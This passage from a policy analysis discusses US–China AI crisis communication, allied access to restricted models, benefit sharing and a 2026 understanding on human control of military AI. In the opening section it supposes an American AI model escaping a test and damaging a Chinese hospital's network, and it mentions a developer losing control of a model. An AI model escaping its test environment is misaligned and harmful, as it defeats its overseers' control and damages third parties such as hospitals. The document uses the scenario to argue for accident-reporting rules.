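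Such a channel would matter most when an attack could be either an accident or deliberate. Suppose an American model escapes from a test and damages a Chinese hospital's network, and Chinese officials think an accident and a deliberate attack equally likely. They also assume the following about how the United States behaves:

| Use of the channel | Accidents it reports | Attacks it passes off as accidents | Chance of an accident after an alert | Chance of an accident after silence |
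|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 30% | 75% | 12.5% |
| Rare | 40% | 10% | 80% | 40% |

An alert is reassuring in both cases, but Chinese officials would interpret silence differently in each. If Washington normally reports accidents, they will take silence as strong evidence of an attack. That puts pressure on a government to report, but it is dangerous if the government does not know about an accident because the company has not noticed it or has kept quiet. A channel between governments therefore also needs a rule requiring companies to report accidents quickly.

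A government may also decide against warning a rival which systems are in danger, because the warning could reveal what its model can do or that its developer lost control of it. The Soviet Union kept quiet after the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986, and Swedish technicians detected the radiation two days later. Within five months, states agreed on a convention requiring early notice of accidents that could affect other countries. Sensors can detect radiation across a border without the responsible state's help, but there is often no equivalent for AI. Investigators can spend weeks tracing a cyberattack and still disagree about its origin.

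Political disputes can close a communication channel just when it is needed. China suspended a military hotline with the United States in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but then made little use of it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Their defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 to discuss improving crisis communication. An AI channel under the trade talks might survive a military dispute more easily, but it would be vulnerable to a trade dispute.

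### Guaranteed access for allies' defenders

Allied organisations already use restricted models, but the order of June 2026 showed that their access depended on the American government. A guarantee would have to bind that government as well as the developer. It could, for example, set a minimum notice period before any cut-off, so that a hospital or bank had time to switch to a fallback. It could also give allied defenders each new model a fixed time before general release.

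Under these terms the developer would keep the weights on its own servers, so an ally could use the model but not copy it. To find flaws in its own systems, the ally would have to show its private code to a model run by a foreign company, and the results would be a list of ways to break in. The ally, rather than the developer, would then face the trade-off between transparency and security. A defence ministry might agree to use the model to check its website but not its weapons.

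Running a copy of the model on guarded computers in the allied country would keep the ally's code in that country. The developer could hold the keys, or both sides could have to approve each use. NATO has had a similar arrangement since the Cold War, when the United States first stationed nuclear bombs at European bases, under American custody, for allied aircraft to carry in a war. This gave allies a part in the defence without control of the weapons. But a model's weights are easier to copy than a guarded bomb, because a thief needs only one successful intrusion to take them. More copies in more countries would also give a rival more reason to think that a military bloc was arming.

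A written guarantee cannot stop a government determined to break it. An ally is best protected when the government holding the capability needs something from it in return, such as a site for data centres or information about attacks. Britain regained American nuclear cooperation in 1958 partly because it had its own research to offer.

### Sharing benefits without sharing the model

Rivals are unlikely to get access to a withheld model, but they can still receive some of its output, as they already do through Project Glasswing's open-source repairs. A government could also offer to scan foreign hospital systems, or share medical discoveries and part of the revenue.

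In the RAND model of acceleration, such sharing makes restraint easier by raising *B*, the payoff of the country that comes second. With the values used earlier for the other terms and a danger cost of 1.5, restraint holds if *B* is at least 2.5. Suppose *B* would be 1 if the winner shared nothing and 7 if it shared generously. A rival that thinks the promise of sharing will be kept with probability *q* expects a payoff of 1 + 6*q*, which reaches 2.5 when *q* is 25%. In this example, the promise could therefore be enough even if most officials doubted it. It would not be enough for a country that feared conquest, because a share of the revenue is worth little to a country that has lost its independence.

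Sharing the benefits of a capability can also spread the capability itself. In the 1950s, the United States and Canada helped India build a research reactor on the understanding that it was for peaceful purposes. India used plutonium from the reactor in a nuclear explosion in 1974. Sharing software patches or access to an AI model poses a milder version of this risk, because attackers can study the patches and rivals can use the model's answers to train their own models.

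A Chinese hospital that receives a list of 50 flaws cannot tell whether the holder found only those 50 or found 60 and kept the ten best for its spies. EternalBlue makes that suspicion reasonable. The hospital could hide a few known flaws in its code and see whether the holder reports them, but this tests only how thorough the search is, because a dishonest holder could report every ordinary flaw and still keep back the few that its intelligence service wanted. Sharing benefits may win over countries with no programme of their own more easily than it reassures a military rival.

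### The November understanding on human control

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

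The Chinese account is vaguer. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should guard against safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's summary mentioned no limits on military systems. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks contained the agreement Bessent described. The leaders may have agreed on more than the Chinese side published, or Bessent may have described a general remark as a specific commitment.

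Even his version leaves the main terms open, including whether an officer must approve each strike or may approve a whole operation and leave the rest to a machine. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither government has explained how the understanding would work, and according to Centrum.cz, neither has published any rules or a way to check them. A cyberattack may not count as a "major military operation", and a person could satisfy the rule by pressing a button at the start of the attack.

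Compliance would be hard to check because of the trade-off between transparency and security. To confirm that humans made the decisions, an inspector would have to study the software that commands the forces, which no military will show to an enemy. Xi and President Joe Biden's November 2024 agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons also had no provision for inspection. But it was easier to believe, because neither country had an obvious reason to hand that decision to a machine, whereas both have a reason to do so in cyber operations and drone warfare, where speed is an advantage.

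The understanding requires little of either side and does not change what each side possesses. It might still help if officers on both sides began to write it into their own rules. Patell and Guest's work on signals of restraint suggests that a rival will take the understanding more seriously if there are consequences for the side that breaks it, and so far there are almost none.

The American government has also ruled out some stronger forms of agreement. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA, although Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a report in which he said both leaders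 wanted regulations. Under this policy, an international authority like the one proposed in 1946 seems out of reach, but the two governments could still make agreements with each other.

### Talks and tighter controls at the same time

In the autumn of 2026, the two governments talked more about AI while restricting more of what they sold each other:

| Date | Talks | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| September | First AI dialogue; plan for an incident channel | |
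| 16 October | | China publishes its draft export list |
| 2–3 November | Defence officials discuss crisis communication | |
| 16 November | | The United States issues its rule on remote computing |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | The American rule takes effect |
| 27 November | Date set for the next AI dialogue | |

United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) gives the date of the next dialogue. The two governments also agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

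The dates give little support to the idea that chip controls pressured China into talks. The dialogue began two months before the November rule, and the governments had agreed in September to meet again by November. Trump was in Shenzhen for a summit of Pacific economies that would have taken place anyway. Earlier American controls could have made China more willing to talk, but they date back to 2022, and China has had other reasons to want a dialogue, including its own worries about dangerous models.

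It is just as hard to show that the rule damaged the talks. Two Chinese ministries objected to it, and a *China Daily* editorial the week before had said Washington was contradicting itself by promoting AI cooperation while restricting technology exports. Xi still met Trump, and though the talks might have produced a written text if the rule had come later, nobody can know that from one summit.

Bessent leads the dialogue, and Mint reports that his department wrote the chip rule with the National Security Council, so a split between moderates and hawks in Washington does not explain the pattern either. He may have wanted the rule as leverage, or seen the dialogue and the rule as separate tasks. He told CNBC that human control of military decisions had nothing to do with competition, and that keeping a technological lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. An American investigation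 into suspected chip smuggling had also increased the pressure for tighter controls that month.

Rising capabilities could have caused both developments, since a government that finds AI more dangerous has reason both to talk to its rival and to restrict that rival's access to chips. A trade of one for the other, such as licences for Chinese companies in return for outside evaluation of their models, would be better evidence of a link. Neither government had announced such a trade by the end of November.
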